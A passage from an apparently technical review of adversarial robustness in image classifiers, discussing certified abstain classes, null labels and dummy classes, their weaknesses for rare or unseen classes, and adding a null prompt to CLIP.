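where z_a is the score of the abstain class. A certificate requires this for every wrong class and every change within the budget. This is the mirror image of the attacker's condition, so no attack within the budget can get around a certified answer by avoiding the abstain class. The training loss has one part for clean images, one for attacked images without the abstain class, and one that takes the smaller of the classifier's and the detector's loss. The last part rewards the network for whichever is easier on a given image, answering correctly or abstaining. To make the guarantee cover every allowed change, the training also uses bounds on how far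 such changes can move the scores.

Even with a perfect null label, an attacker can still cause the null answer on purpose. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver when it gets a null label, and that a doctor could order another test. Both are much safer than acting on a wrong label. But if a small perturbation reliably produces the null label, as in Roos's networks above ε = 0.1, someone could make a car hand over control at every altered sign. Whether a null answer counts as a failed attack depends on how much harm a refusal does. DUCAT avoids this problem because it maps every dummy class back to a real label.

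### Extra labels beside rare and unseen classes

The experiments on null labels and dummy classes used datasets with hundreds or thousands of training images per class on average. With rare classes, the extra labels would probably cause new errors. Suppose a training set has 5,000 horses and 50 zebras, and null images make up half of all training data, as in Roos's study. The null label then has 5,050 examples, about 100 times as many as "zebra". The network would therefore tend to assign unclear zebras to the null label, just as a network without a null label tends to assign them to "horse". Accuracy on horses would fall much less. An overall accuracy of 99% could hide the errors on zebras, because there are so few of them.

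Dummy classes have a different problem when the real class is rare. "Dummy zebra" can learn only from attacked versions of the same 50 photographs, so its training data has little variety no matter how many perturbations the developer computes for each one.

For unseen classes, there are no attacked images to train a dummy class on. A developer could try to construct "dummy zebra" by applying a shift learned on the seen classes to the zebra's attribute list, but the studies of dummy classes did not test this. A single null label is easier to add because all classes can share it. However, null images like Roos's tighten the regions around the classes that the network trained on, and a genuine photograph of an unseen animal may well fall outside all of them. The system would then reject the images that a zero-shot classifier is meant to recognise.

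CLIP's users could add a null label by typing one, such as "a photo that someone has tampered with". This is unlikely to catch many attacks, because attacked images tend to match the sentence for a wrong class unusually well, so the sentence about tampering would rarely be the best match.
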